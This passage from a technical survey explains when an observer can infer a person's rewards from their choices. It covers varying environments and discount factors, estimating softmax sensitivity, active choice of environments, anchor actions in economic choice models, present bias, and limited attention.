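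The observer can also allow fewer kinds of reward. If they assume that the reward depends only on where the person is, "likes being in the park" is the only explanation left in the table. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can then identify the reward from one environment, under the same rank condition as with two discount factors, provided that a reward of this kind fits at all, which it often won't. For example, if the person stayed in the park 90% of the time but still left home 73% of the time, no reward that depends only on place could explain both numbers.

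A less drastic restriction is to write the reward as a weighted sum of d known features, such as distance, cost and comfort, so that the observer has to find d weights instead of a separate reward for every state and action. Rolland and colleagues add the features to the matrix as extra columns and equations. If some combination of the features gives the same reward everywhere, the required rank is 2|S| + d − 1, and the reward is identified only up to a constant. If no combination does, a rank of 2|S| + d identifies the reward exactly, because adding a constant would produce a reward outside the allowed class. This works only if the features cover what the person cares about.

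### Rewards that no environment reveals

Suppose the example also includes weather, where rain today affects the chance of rain tomorrow but nothing the person does affects the weather. The person may hate rain or not mind it. Subtracting 5 from every reward on rainy days doesn't change their choices, because every option on a given day loses the same amount and no choice changes the chance of future rain.

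Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the state includes an *exogenous* variable, meaning one that changes independently of the person's actions and the other variables. Observing more environments does not help, even if the weather differs between them. Models of real decisions often include exogenous variables, such as market prices, customer demand and the spread of wildfires, so full identification will often be impossible.

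However, the missing information may not matter. A helper does not need to know how much the person dislikes rain if it only advises them whether to go to the park today, but it does if it advises them whether to move to a drier city.

An observer can therefore sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without identifying the whole reward. Economists often want such predictions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish drivers valued under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and used the estimates to predict how they would respond to a lower tax. Denmark had rarely changed the tax much, so past behaviour under other rates offered little guidance.

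Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition under which two observed environments are enough to predict behaviour in a third. The third environment adds |S| unknown values to the system, one for each state. If its equations raise the rank by exactly |S|, they only determine those new values, so observing the person there would add no information about the reward. Every reward that fits the first two environments then leads to the right policy in the third. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits the first two gives a worse policy in the third.

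This condition implies that if one action's transition matrix *commutes* with all the others (applying the two in either order gives the same result), then observing behaviour at two levels of patience (discount factors) is enough to predict behaviour at any third. An action that changes nothing, such as "stay" in the park example, always commutes. Without a commuting action the prediction can fail, as Rolland and colleagues show with an example that has three states and two actions.

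### Tests with computed behaviour

Cao and colleagues tested their method on a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They computed the policy for γ = 0.95 and searched from six random starting points for a reward that would reproduce it. Every search found a reward that fitted almost perfectly, but none recovered the true one. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the searches consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the remaining errors were about a tenth as large.

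In a wider set of tests, Rolland and colleagues found that the matrix always had the required rank of 35 in 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions. They also tested a grid of 100 squares on which moves sometimes went wrong. There, they could identify the reward by observing demonstrators at error rates of 20% and 40%, or by keeping the error rate fixed and changing the discount factor.

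Rolland and colleagues then added a wind that blew the demonstrator an extra square in a random direction. The state included the current wind direction, which nobody could influence, so the reward was no longer identifiable. But four demonstrators acting under different mixtures of winds were enough to infer a reward that gave the right policy under a new mixture, and a fifth added no further information. The researchers suspect that four were enough because there were four wind directions.

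Their last test was a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model had 400 states, so identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but observing the firm at two levels of productivity risk gave a rank of only 552. The inferred reward still predicted how the firm would invest at a much higher level of risk. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. With this assumption, the larger matrix had a rank of 803, which is 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered all three weights exactly.

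All these tests confirm the algebra, but in them the observer knows the demonstrators' exact policies, and the simulated demonstrators choose just as the theorems assume. The tests are therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour an observer would need to see, or how well the method would work on people.

### What the theorems assume about the person

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward can fit any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. The theorems here avoid that result by fixing the planner in advance. They assume that the person makes softmax choices with the same known β in every environment and has correct beliefs about the dynamics, and that the observer knows γ. The reward for taking a given action in a given state must also stay the same across environments. This condition would fail in the park example if the person's pleasure came from arriving, because a move that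 fails half the time would give that pleasure half as often.

Rolland and colleagues show that the rank condition still holds for a broader family of planners, in which the probability of each action depends smoothly on its value in some other known way. The result doesn't cover someone who always takes the best option, since their choices show which option is best but not how much better it is than the others.

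If β is constant but unknown, two environments still reveal a good deal. Multiply the equation for the reward by β, and write u for βV:

β r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + u(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) u(s′)

β and r now appear only as the product βr. The subtraction works as before, and the same rank condition identifies βr up to a constant. The observer learns the relative sizes of the reward gaps but not their scale. In the park example, they learn that β times the advantage of a step in the park over a step at home is 1.11. They can't determine the sign either, because no change to the dynamics rules out the flipped explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

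One known-reward task supplies both the scale and the sign. If the person presses the better-paying of two buttons often enough to give β = 0.5 per token, the advantage of being in the park is 1.11/0.5, or about 2.2 tokens per step. This assumes that β is the same on the buttons as in the park. An action of known value inside the environment would serve the same purpose as the buttons. Varying the dynamics separates present from future reward, and the known reward converts the result into units that the observer can use for trade-offs.

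The value of β also has to be the same in both environments. Suppose someone who only enjoys setting out becomes slightly more careless when moves start failing, so that β drops from 1 to 0.9. They now choose the park 71% of the time instead of 73%. An observer who assumes that β is constant would infer a Δ of 1.2 and conclude that the person likes being in the park. The equations would fit perfectly, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data. If moves never worked, the same carelessness would produce an error of only 0.11 in Δ, which is another reason to prefer environments that differ sharply.

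*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which dynamics to observe next. It also assumes that the observer knows the temperature, 1/β. If the assumed temperature is wrong, the method's guarantees hold only with an extra error term.

False beliefs make the equations fail in a different way, because the person plans with the dynamics they believe in while the observer puts the real ones into the equations. Suppose the person who likes being in the park has not noticed that half of their moves now fail, so they still choose the park 73% of the time. The observer sees that a large change in the dynamics did not affect the person's choices and infers that Δ is 0, which describes someone who enjoys setting out but has no preference for being in the park.

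An observer who knew about the false belief would avoid this wrong conclusion but still could not recover the reward. The observer could replace the real dynamics in the equations with the believed ones, perhaps after estimating them on known-reward tasks as Reddy and colleagues did. But the person believes both environments are the same, so the rank drops back to 2. A second environment is informative only if the person knows it is different.

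## Choosing which tasks and environments to observe

Few people will sit through thousands of trials, so it matters which choices an observer asks them to make. In the token example, 200 presses with a gap of 2 tokens measured β to within about 16%. A larger gap would have given a better estimate from the same number of presses.

### The best gap for measuring β

If one button pays d tokens more than the other, a softmax chooser presses it with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βd)). A small rise in β raises p at the rate d p(1 − p). The variance of a single press is p(1 − p). *Fisher information*, the usual measure of how much one observation reveals about a parameter, is here the square of the rate divided by the variance:

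I(β) = [d p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = d² p(1 − p)

The standard error of β after n presses is about 1/√(n I).

A larger gap increases the effect of β on behaviour but makes mistakes rarer. Choices give the most information about β when βd(2p − 1) = 2, or βd is about 2.4. At that point, the person presses the better button about 92% of the time. With β = 0.5, the best gap is about 4.8 tokens.

| Gap in tokens | Correct presses | Information per press | Standard error of β after 200 presses |
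|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No estimate |
| 1 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 4.8 | 92% | 1.76 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 98% | 1.13 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 99.8% | 0.36 | Often no upper limit on β |

About 90 presses at the best gap give as much information about β as 200 at a gap of 2. The first row shows that choices between equal options contain no information about β, even though they are the hardest to predict, so tasks should not be chosen just because their outcomes are hard to predict.

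The best gap depends on β, which the observer doesn't know. A gap chosen for a guessed β gives 58% of the information available at the best gap if the true β is half the guess, and 42% if it is double. The observer can therefore start with a guess and adjust the gap as the presses come in. *Knowing what to know* (2023) describes *adaptive design optimisation*, which automates this by choosing the question whose answer should be most informative on average, given the current beliefs about the parameter.

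Starting with a small gap is safer. With a gap of 4.8 tokens, the person has an 18% chance of making no mistakes in 20 presses, compared with 0.2% for a gap of 2 tokens. Simulations in *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (2015) show that maximum-likelihood estimates of β tend to be too high when data are scarce.

### Why one gap is not enough

Using several gaps also tests the softmax formula. A score of 92% at 4.8 tokens fits either a person with β = 0.5 or a person with β = 0.68 who presses at random on one trial in ten. At 12 tokens, the first person would make about one mistake in 400 presses and the second about one in 20. So a gap can be very useful for testing the formula even if it is poor for estimating β.

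On the target task, the second account gives a reward gap of 2.6 tokens instead of 3, if the random presses continue.

Other departures from softmax matter less. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) mentions probit, which replaces the softmax curve with one based on the normal distribution. A probit curve that gives 92% at 4.8 tokens gives 72% at 2 tokens, where softmax gives 73%. Detecting this difference would take thousands of presses, but the inferred target gap would change only from 3 tokens to 3.1. A sensible plan would put most presses near 5 tokens and some at 0, 2 and 12.

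### Building any environment

Choosing environments is harder because an environment can have hundreds of unknown rewards. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) first consider an observer who can set the dynamics freely. They assume that the demonstrator always takes the best action, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer sees the complete policy in each environment.

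Optimal choices do not reveal the scale of the reward or a constant added to it in any environment. Amin and Singh treat this ambiguity as a choice of units and set the reward of the worst state to 0 and that of the best to 1. They call the remaining ambiguity *experimental* because further experiments can remove it.

Their algorithm finds the best state with a knockout tournament. In each round, it pairs up the remaining states and lets the demonstrator either stay in one state permanently or move permanently to its partner. A single environment can hold all the pairs, so one environment is enough to halve the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

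The algorithm then offers a gamble in each remaining state. The demonstrator can stay there, or accept a probability α of ending up in the worst state forever and 1 − α of ending up in the best. If the demonstrator stays when α is 0.5, the state is worth at least 0.5, and the next environment offers better odds. Each environment halves the range of possible values for every state at once.

With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of 0.01, it takes about 7 environments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst and 7 to measure the others. The logarithmic growth applies only to the number of environments, and the observer still needs nearly 900 separate choices in this example.

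The method also depends heavily on the demonstrator never making a mistake. Suppose a state is worth 0.3, and the demonstrator mistakenly stays there instead of taking the even gamble. The algorithm then sets 0.5 as the lower bound on the state's value and never tests anything lower. Such mistakes are likely because the search converges on gambles worth almost the same as staying, and a softmax chooser picks the worse of two nearly equal options almost half the time. An observer who knew β could allow for this by repeating questions and computing probabilities instead of ruling values out.

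### Choosing from a fixed menu

Most observers can't send people from any state to any other, but they may be able to choose from a list of possible environments. Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of the set of rewards that fit everything observed so far. Their greedy method calculates how much of this volume each environment would eliminate under the least helpful response, then picks the environment that would eliminate the most.

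Greedy methods can go badly wrong when early choices spoil later ones. This cannot happen here because the volume eliminated is *submodular*, which means that an experiment never eliminates more by being done later. Any reward it would eliminate from the current set was also in the larger earlier sets, so it would have eliminated at least as much if done earlier.

So if some strategy can guarantee a certain cut with n environments, some environment always closes at least 1/n of the remaining distance to that cut. After B greedy choices, the remaining distance is at most exp(−B/n) of the original distance. To get within 1% of that cut, the greedy method needs at most 4.6 times as many environments as the best strategy.

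That guarantee is weaker than it sounds when there are many states. With 100 unknown rewards, eliminating 99% of the volume could mean narrowing each reward's range by less than 5%, since 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01. Narrowing every range to a tenth of its width requires reducing the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, and the bound then allows the greedy method to use 230 times as many environments as the best strategy.

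The method did much better than this in a simulation modelled on behavioural psychology. Amin and Singh imagined a psychologist who can build walls in a 10-by-10 maze to learn what a mouse likes. One square was worth 10 to the mouse (a food pellet, say), five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. If the mouse's shortest path to the pellet runs past a shiny object, its route doesn't show whether it cares about the object. Another maze that puts the two in different directions can settle this, and varying the distances shows how much the mouse will give up for each.

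The simulated mouse behaved optimally. With only one maze, the largest error in any square's value was above 5, even for the best of many combinations of maze and settings. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had reduced this error to 0.27. The better of two random methods still had an error of 0.97, which could mean missing one of the smaller rewards almost entirely, and it seemed to have stopped improving. The greedy method reached that level after 16 mazes.

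### Learning from corrections

A deployed assistant usually cannot choose its tasks. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the learner faces a series of tasks and acts on a person's behalf. Each task has a known reward, such as parking the car, and the person adds an unknown reward that is the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. If the learner's plan falls short of the best plan by more than ε, the person objects and demonstrates the best one.

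The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere that contains every reward it still considers possible, and plans as if the reward at the centre were true. Each correction shows that the demonstrated plan is better than the learner's by more than ε, although the centre reward ranks it no higher. The true reward must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. Its volume shrinks by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), where d is the number of unknown reward values. Rewards very close to the true one always survive, so this can't go on forever, and the number of corrections is at most

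2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

With ten unknown values and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065 corrections, no matter how many tasks the learner faces. An adversary who picks the tasks can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d log(1/ε). It does this by asking about each unknown value in turn, with the known reward set so that the learner has an even chance of being wrong.

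A learner can need few corrections without knowing the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy one demonstration and may never find out what the person wants in other tasks. If it can choose its own tasks, it can identify every value to within ε, and the number of demonstrations it needs grows as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. It does this by raising and lowering the known reward until the person's choice changes, which also reveals the scale that Amin and Singh's first method did not determine.

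Usually the person can show only one example of good behaviour, not a complete policy. Amin and colleagues have the person start from the state where the learner went wrong, because a demonstration that began afresh might never reach that state. The learner then pools several corrections before each update, and the bound on mistakes grows by a factor of about 1/ε².

### Newer methods and their gains

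Later methods drop the assumption of perfect choices. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) assume softmax choice. For each environment, they find the plan that does best on average across the rewards they still consider plausible, then calculate how much worse it does than a plan made knowing the true reward. They observe the person in the environment where that gap is largest, which avoids collecting demonstrations about details that would never affect a plan.

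In a maze with three goals and patches of lava, observing the demonstrator in three chosen layouts was enough to find all the goals and most of the lava. Observing three random layouts was not enough, nor was repeatedly observing one layout, where the demonstrator always went to the nearest goal.

The researchers also tested a version for larger problems, giving each method 50 demonstrations. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the demonstrator's performance. Under new conditions, chosen environments led to scores of 71 in a continuous maze and 69 for a simulated swimming robot, compared with 53 on each for randomly picked environments. For two other simulated robots, random picks scored slightly higher (56 against 52, and 40 against 35), but the differences were within the margin of error. Learning from a single environment scored lowest of the three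 on every task.

In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) start the demonstrator where they expect the demonstration to most reduce uncertainty about the reward. They compared this with an older rule that starts the demonstrator wherever their actions are hardest to predict. One of their grids had a jail square that the demonstrator could not leave. All actions there have the same value, so a softmax demonstrator acts at random. The older rule therefore chose the jail every time, and the demonstrations gave no information about the reward. Similarly, an observer can't learn about β by offering a choice between two buttons that give the same reward.

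Villin and colleagues measure how much information each environment would add to what has already been collected, taking into account which parts of the reward affect behaviour in that environment. Their method cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the most informative environment each time. They compared it with several alternatives in simulations, after 100 demonstrations. The table shows each method's worst loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100.

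| How the observer picks environments | Menu of equally different environments | Menu with uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Most informative from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Most informative after cycling through the menu | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Largest expected loss (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| The same one every time | 18.2 | 24.4 |

When the environments all differ from one another to a similar degree, taking them in turn works almost as well as any clever selection rule, and nearly all the benefit comes from using more than one. Careful selection helps when the available environments include many near-duplicates and a few unusual ones. With 100 random mazes to choose from, selecting the most informative ones from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The version that skips the initial cycle through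 the environments did best, even though the mathematical guarantee requires that cycle.

The method often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. A softmax demonstrator who wanders evenly around such a maze reveals that no reachable square is better than the others, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had described unsolvable mazes as yielding no information. I would not rely on this inference with people, who might give up or keep testing the walls for a way out.

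### When the demonstrator is biased

Both methods from Amin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so a biased demonstrator can make them permanently discard the true reward. Suppose an assistant advises the graduate student with the deadline to start five weeks ahead. The student objects and demonstrates starting four weeks ahead, as usual. The assistant may then eliminate every reward under which finishing on time matters enough to justify starting earlier, including the student's real one. Amin and colleagues write that a poor plan should arguably not count as a mistake if the person fails to notice it. That is reasonable for someone who judges plans well, but a biased person may also approve of plans that harm them.

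The newer methods allow for random slips but not for consistent errors. Bajgar and colleagues set β in advance. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their Bayesian method can estimate β along with the reward. But observing different dynamics identifies only the product of β and the reward, so separating them depends on the prior. Villin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss from assuming the wrong β. The bound grows with the square of the relative error, so it is 25 times as large for a 50% error as for a 10% error. More demonstrations don't reduce this loss.

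Careful selection can even favor the environments where a bias most distorts the inferred rewards. Suppose the mouse walks 4 steps to the shiny object instead of 11 to the food, and can stay at whichever it reaches. With a discount factor of 0.8, an optimal mouse would do this only if the object were worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, as much as the food. If the mouse's discount factor is really 0.7, the object may be worth as little as 8% as much. Long distances are useful for comparing rewards, but they also magnify any error in the assumed discount factor.

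One remedy is to account for people's biases when designing the environment. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) modify environments so that people reveal their goals sooner. They measure an environment by the largest number of steps a person could take before their path reveals their goal. Earlier work mostly calculated these paths for someone who acts optimally. Their method can instead use someone who overvalues immediate rewards, or a model trained on human behaviour. In experiments with people, the redesigned environments made goals easier to recognise.

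This requires a model of the bias before the observer chooses the environments, which is a good reason to start with known-reward tasks. If the observer learned from those tasks that the mouse plans only six steps ahead, they would know that food 11 steps away has no effect on its choice, however much it likes food. A maze with the food 6 steps away and the object 2 steps away would be far more informative.

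## Changing the options on offer and inserting options of known value

An observer who cannot change how the world responds to a person's actions may still be able to change the person's options. The observer can add an option whose value they know, remove an option, or delay all the options by a month.

### An action whose reward is known

A single environment leaves one number per state undetermined. Economists who work on dynamic discrete choice often determine these numbers using an *anchor action*, one whose reward the analyst knows in every state. In the classic example, John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the analyst knows what a new engine costs. In other studies the anchor is leaving or doing nothing, and the analyst sets its reward to zero.

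Rawat and Rust point out that an anchor supplies exactly the missing numbers if the observer knows γ and the dynamics. It leaves |S|(|A| − 1) unknown rewards, as many as the policy has free parameters. If the observer must also infer the person's beliefs about the dynamics, many more numbers are missing, because those beliefs include a probability for every combination of state, action and next state.

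Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that an anchor identifies all the other rewards, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* sets out the steps. Call the anchor a₀ and suppose the observer knows β. The log-odds of any other action against the anchor give the difference between their values:

log [π(a | s) / π(a₀ | s)] = β (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀))

To get the values themselves, the observer writes the softmax equation for the anchor alone:

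V(s) = r(s, a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) V(s′)

V is now the only unknown, and the linear equations, one for each state, have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The less often someone takes the anchor, the better their other options must be, so the higher V is. The observer then subtracts the discounted future value from each Q to get the immediate reward.

In the park example, the person leaves home 73% of the time and stays in the park 73% of the time, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the observer assumes that staying put is worth 0 in both places, then V(home) = 1.31 + 0.9 V(home), which gives 13.1, and V(park) = 0.31 + 0.9 V(park), which gives 3.1. Leaving home is then worth 10, and leaving the park is worth −10.

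### A wrong anchor fits just as well

Suppose this person likes being in the park and gets a reward of 1.11 for each step there, whatever they do. The assumed reward for staying is then correct at home but 1.11 too low in the park. The table shows how this mistake affects the other rewards.

| | Stay at home | Leave home | Stay in the park | Leave the park | Value of starting in the park instead of at home |
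|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Inferred with staying set to 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Both rows reproduce the observed behaviour perfectly. The mistake of 1.11 becomes an error of 11.1 in the last column because someone who stays put can stay again at every later step, and the equations include the mistake each time. This multiplies the mistake by 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

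Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because predictions for a new environment can be wrong even when the fit is perfect. The inferred reward predicts that the person would leave home 86% of the time if half of all moves started to fail, but the true figure is 71%. It also predicts that they would almost always try to leave if moves never worked, but they would actually try half the time.

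*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives a less cautious account of the anchor, describing it as a normalisation that does not limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true in that the model can still fit any softmax behaviour. But choosing a separate number for each state amounts to deciding how good it is to be in that state, unlike adding the same constant to every reward, which is harmless.

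Some predictions hold even if the anchor is wrong. For example, if someone offers the person a bonus of known value each time they leave home, and the dynamics stay the same, all the rewards that fitted the old behaviour predict the same new behaviour, because the differences between them still cancel out over time. A wrong anchor causes errors when the dynamics change, or when the observer wants to know how good a situation is for the person.

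### Leaving for good

An anchor that ends the task is safer than one that keeps the person in it. If leaving leads to a final state worth nothing, the term for the future disappears:

V(s) = r(s, leave) − (1/β) log π(leave | s)

An error of 1 in the reward for leaving now causes an error of 1 in V instead of 10.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, used this kind of anchor to study people who read fiction in episodes. Readers could pay for the next episode, wait for free access, or give up on the story. They used a neural network that splits each choice into an immediate reward and a correction for the value of what comes later. Rawat and Rust explain that this split is not unique when rewards depend on actions, because a change in one part can offset a change in the other. Setting both the reward for leaving and the value of the final state to zero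 makes the split unique.

An example shows what the anchor adds. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of giving up before episode 1 and a 2% chance of giving up before episode 2. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the values at these two points are 2.3 and 3.9. If the only alternative to giving up is to read on, the reward for reading episode 1 is log 0.9 + 2.3 − 0.9 × 3.9, or about −1.3. The reader's enjoyment of episode 1 is therefore worth less than its price and the effort of reading it, and the reader continues for the sake of what follows. An observer who saw only that 90% of readers continue might conclude that they liked episode 1.

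The study covered 15 months of reading and payments. Two groups, one that tends to pay and one that tends to wait, did most of the reading and made nearly all the purchases. The simulations suggested that the platform should charge for its most engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free, so that readers don't give up before the story improves.

Zero is a reasonable guess for the reward for leaving, but readers may hate to abandon a story on a cliffhanger. If annoyance makes the reward for giving up before episode 2 −1 instead of zero, the reward for reading episode 1 becomes −0.4 instead of −1.3, and the model fits the data equally well. Rawat and Rust report that in a field experiment, the model fitted to the control group accurately predicted how the treatment group behaved. That supports the zero anchor if the experiment changed the dynamics, for example by shortening waiting times.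 If it only changed rewards by known amounts, a wrong anchor would have given the same prediction.

### Paying people to stop

An observer who doubts that leaving is worth zero can attach a payment to it. Suppose that in state s the observer makes a surprise offer of m tokens to end the task immediately. A softmax chooser accepts with log-odds

β (m − V(s))

where V(s) is the value of carrying on. Two different offers are enough to find both unknowns. If the person accepts 10 tokens 27% of the time and 12 tokens half the time, the log-odds rise from −1 to 0 over 2 tokens. So β is 0.5 per token and carrying on is worth 12 tokens.

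Repeating this in every state gives V in tokens, and the equations above then give the other rewards in tokens too. The observer measures β in the same situation as the reward, so they do not need an estimate from a separate known-reward task. The offers must come as a surprise, because someone who expects more of them will hold out for a better one. The person may also dislike leaving things unfinished, which would make the true reward for stopping less than m.

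The offer measures what carrying on is worth to the person at that moment, and a bias can distort that measurement. Someone who gives too little weight to the future will accept too little money to stop. To detect that bias, the observer needs to change when the payments arrive.

### Moving both options into the future

The *present-bias factor* κ is an extra weight below 1 on every delayed reward. A present-biased person values a reward r at r if it comes now and at κγᵗr if it comes in t days.

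Suppose κ is 0.8 and the daily γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. The person chooses between 100 now and 110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's payment is worth 0.8 × 110 = 88 to them, so they take the 100. If both payments come 30 days later, the options are worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 and 0.8 × 110 = 88, so they choose the 110.

Exponential discounting, which uses γ alone, can't produce this reversal. Let u(x) be how much the person values x, where u can be any function. In the first choice they compare u(100) with γu(110), and in the second they compare γ³⁰u(100) with γ³¹u(110). The second pair is the first pair multiplied by γ³⁰, so the same option is better both times. Random slips can't explain the reversal either, because under softmax choice the delay brings the percentages closer to 50% but can't move the more popular option below half.

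The reversal shows only that κγ is less than about 0.91, since 110κγ must be below 100. To measure κ, the observer can raise tomorrow's payment until the person is indifferent, which happens at 125. When both payments are delayed by a month, the person is indifferent when the later one is about 100. The ratio of these two amounts, 100/125, gives κ = 0.8 if the person values them in proportion to their size.

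The observer also has to rule out two other explanations. The person may have an unusual need for money today, such as rent, which would make the reward depend on the date. The observer can check by waiting 30 days and then offering to swap the 110 for an immediate 100. Someone who only needed money on the first day will refuse, while a present-biased person will accept. Distrust is harder to rule out, because a person who thinks any delayed payment has a 20% chance of never arriving will make exactly the same choices as someone with κ = 0.8, including accepting the swap. The experimenter therefore has to make the later payments as certain as the immediate ones.

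### Offering to lock in a choice

A present-biased person, like the simulated demonstrators of Shah and colleagues, may be sophisticated and foresee their change of mind, or naive and not foresee it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) points out that both types may make the same poor choice for different reasons, so we can't always tell them apart from the choice alone.

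An offer to commit can distinguish a sophisticated person from a naive one. Suppose the person has chosen 110 on day 31 over 100 on day 30, but will be free to switch on day 30. The observer offers to remove that freedom for a fee, payable today. A sophisticated person expects to switch and end up with the 100, which is worth 80 to them today. Locking in the 110 is worth 88, so they will pay up to 8. A naive person expects to stick with the 110 and sees no reason to pay.

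| | 100 now or 110 tomorrow | The same choice 30 days ahead | Most they would pay today to lock in the 110 | What they take if free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 110 | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | 100 | 110 | 8 | 100 |
| Present-biased and naive | 100 | 110 | 0 | 100 |

The observer needs both tests because naive and unbiased people both refuse to pay. Even together, the tests don't identify people who partly foresee their bias. Someone who thinks their κ will be 0.95 on day 30 expects to value the 110 at 104.5 and wait for it, so they won't pay either.

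Buying a commitment does not prove that the patient choice reflects the person's real values. The person's preference on day 0, when they pay the fee, conflicts with their preference on day 30, when they want the 100, and the commitment only enforces the earlier preference. Treating κ as a bias is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though a person's decision to pay for self-restraint is a good reason for an observer to make it.

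Real commitments are also harder to interpret than this one. Foresight alone doesn't explain why students in a study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch chose early deadlines for their own coursework. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) shows that a present-biased person would never pay for an earlier deadline if the payoff from finishing on each day were an independent draw from the same distribution. The earlier deadline would reduce procrastination, but it would also remove days on which the work might have been easy. So the students either had some other kind of preference or expected their circumstances to change. The paper also shows that the dates on which people finish a task don't identify κ without detailed assumptions about how payoffs vary from day to day, and argues that in most settings there is no convincing reason to make such assumptions.

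Economists have tried to estimate κ from ordinary behaviour using circumstances that affect a person's future rewards but not their current one. Suppose a student learns that a paper due next month will count double. If this does not change how pleasant work is today, any extra work the student does today shows how much weight they put on next month's reward. News about more distant papers helps separate κ from γ, because κ reduces all future rewards by the same proportion while γ reduces distant ones more.

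*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that such evidence can fit several combinations of κ and γ, and that the number of combinations depends on how many periods or states the observer sees. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) gives conditions under which only one combination fits in tasks with a fixed end. Both papers assume that people fully foresee their own bias. The 2025 paper notes that economists often treat demand for commitment as evidence of such foresight, but that no known study of this type has formally used that demand to identify the model.

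### Not noticing an option and not wanting it

An employee who never picks the cheapest pension fund may dislike it or may not know it exists. A helpful assistant should mention the fund to an employee who doesn't know about it, but not to one who dislikes it. Economists call the options a person compares their *consideration set*. An observer sees all the available options and the final choice, but not the consideration set.

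In *Revealed Attention* (2012), Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay show how removing options can help separate values from biases. They assume that people always choose the best option they notice, and that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which options they notice. The second assumption holds, for example, for someone who only looks at the three cheapest funds.

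Suppose an employee picks fund A from a menu of A, B and C, but picks C when B is removed. The employee must have noticed B, since removing an unnoticed fund would have changed nothing. They still chose A when B was available, so they prefer A to B. Without a theory of attention, an observer might dismiss these choices as irrational, because the employee seems to prefer A to C with the first menu and C to A with the second.

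We can't tell from these choices whether the employee prefers A or C. The employee may prefer C but have overlooked it on the longer menu, or may prefer A but have noticed it only when B was there for comparison. Choices from other menus could settle this. If the employee picks C from a menu of A, C and D but picks D once A is removed, they noticed A and preferred C to A.

The main theorem is that applying this rule to every menu, together with transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), gives all the preferences that the choices can reveal. The choices fit the theory exactly when these preferences contain no cycles. If removing an option never changes the choice, the observer can't tell whether the person disliked it or didn't notice it.

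The condition can fail when long menus overwhelm people. Removing a fund the employee never noticed might shorten the list enough for them to spot another one. The theory also doesn't allow for random errors, so with real people an observer would need to repeat each menu often enough to know that a change in choice was not due to chance.

### Attention and prices

Sellers rarely remove products as an experiment, but they often change prices. *What do consumers consider before they choose?* (Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses the fact that people who consider every option respond to prices symmetrically. For example, a $1 rise in fund A's fee increases the share of people choosing fund B by as much as a $1 rise in B's fee increases the share choosing A. Inattention can break this symmetry when a price affects which options people look at.

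Suppose everyone starts in fund A, and only some of them look at fund B. Let μ be the share who look and P the share of those who then choose B, so that B's total share is μP. Raising A's fee makes B more attractive to people who were already looking, and it also increases μ by prompting more people to look. Raising B's fee has only the first effect, in reverse, because people who never look at B don't respond to its fee. The two responses therefore differ in size by the rise in μ multiplied by P.

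Suppose B has 20% of customers. A $1 rise in A's fee adds 1.5 percentage points to B's share, while a $1 rise in B's fee adds only 0.5 points to A's. The difference is 1 point, or 5% of B's share, so the number of people who look at B rises by about 5% for each extra dollar on A's fee. To find the total number who look, the observer also needs a starting point, such as a fee for A so high that everyone looks.

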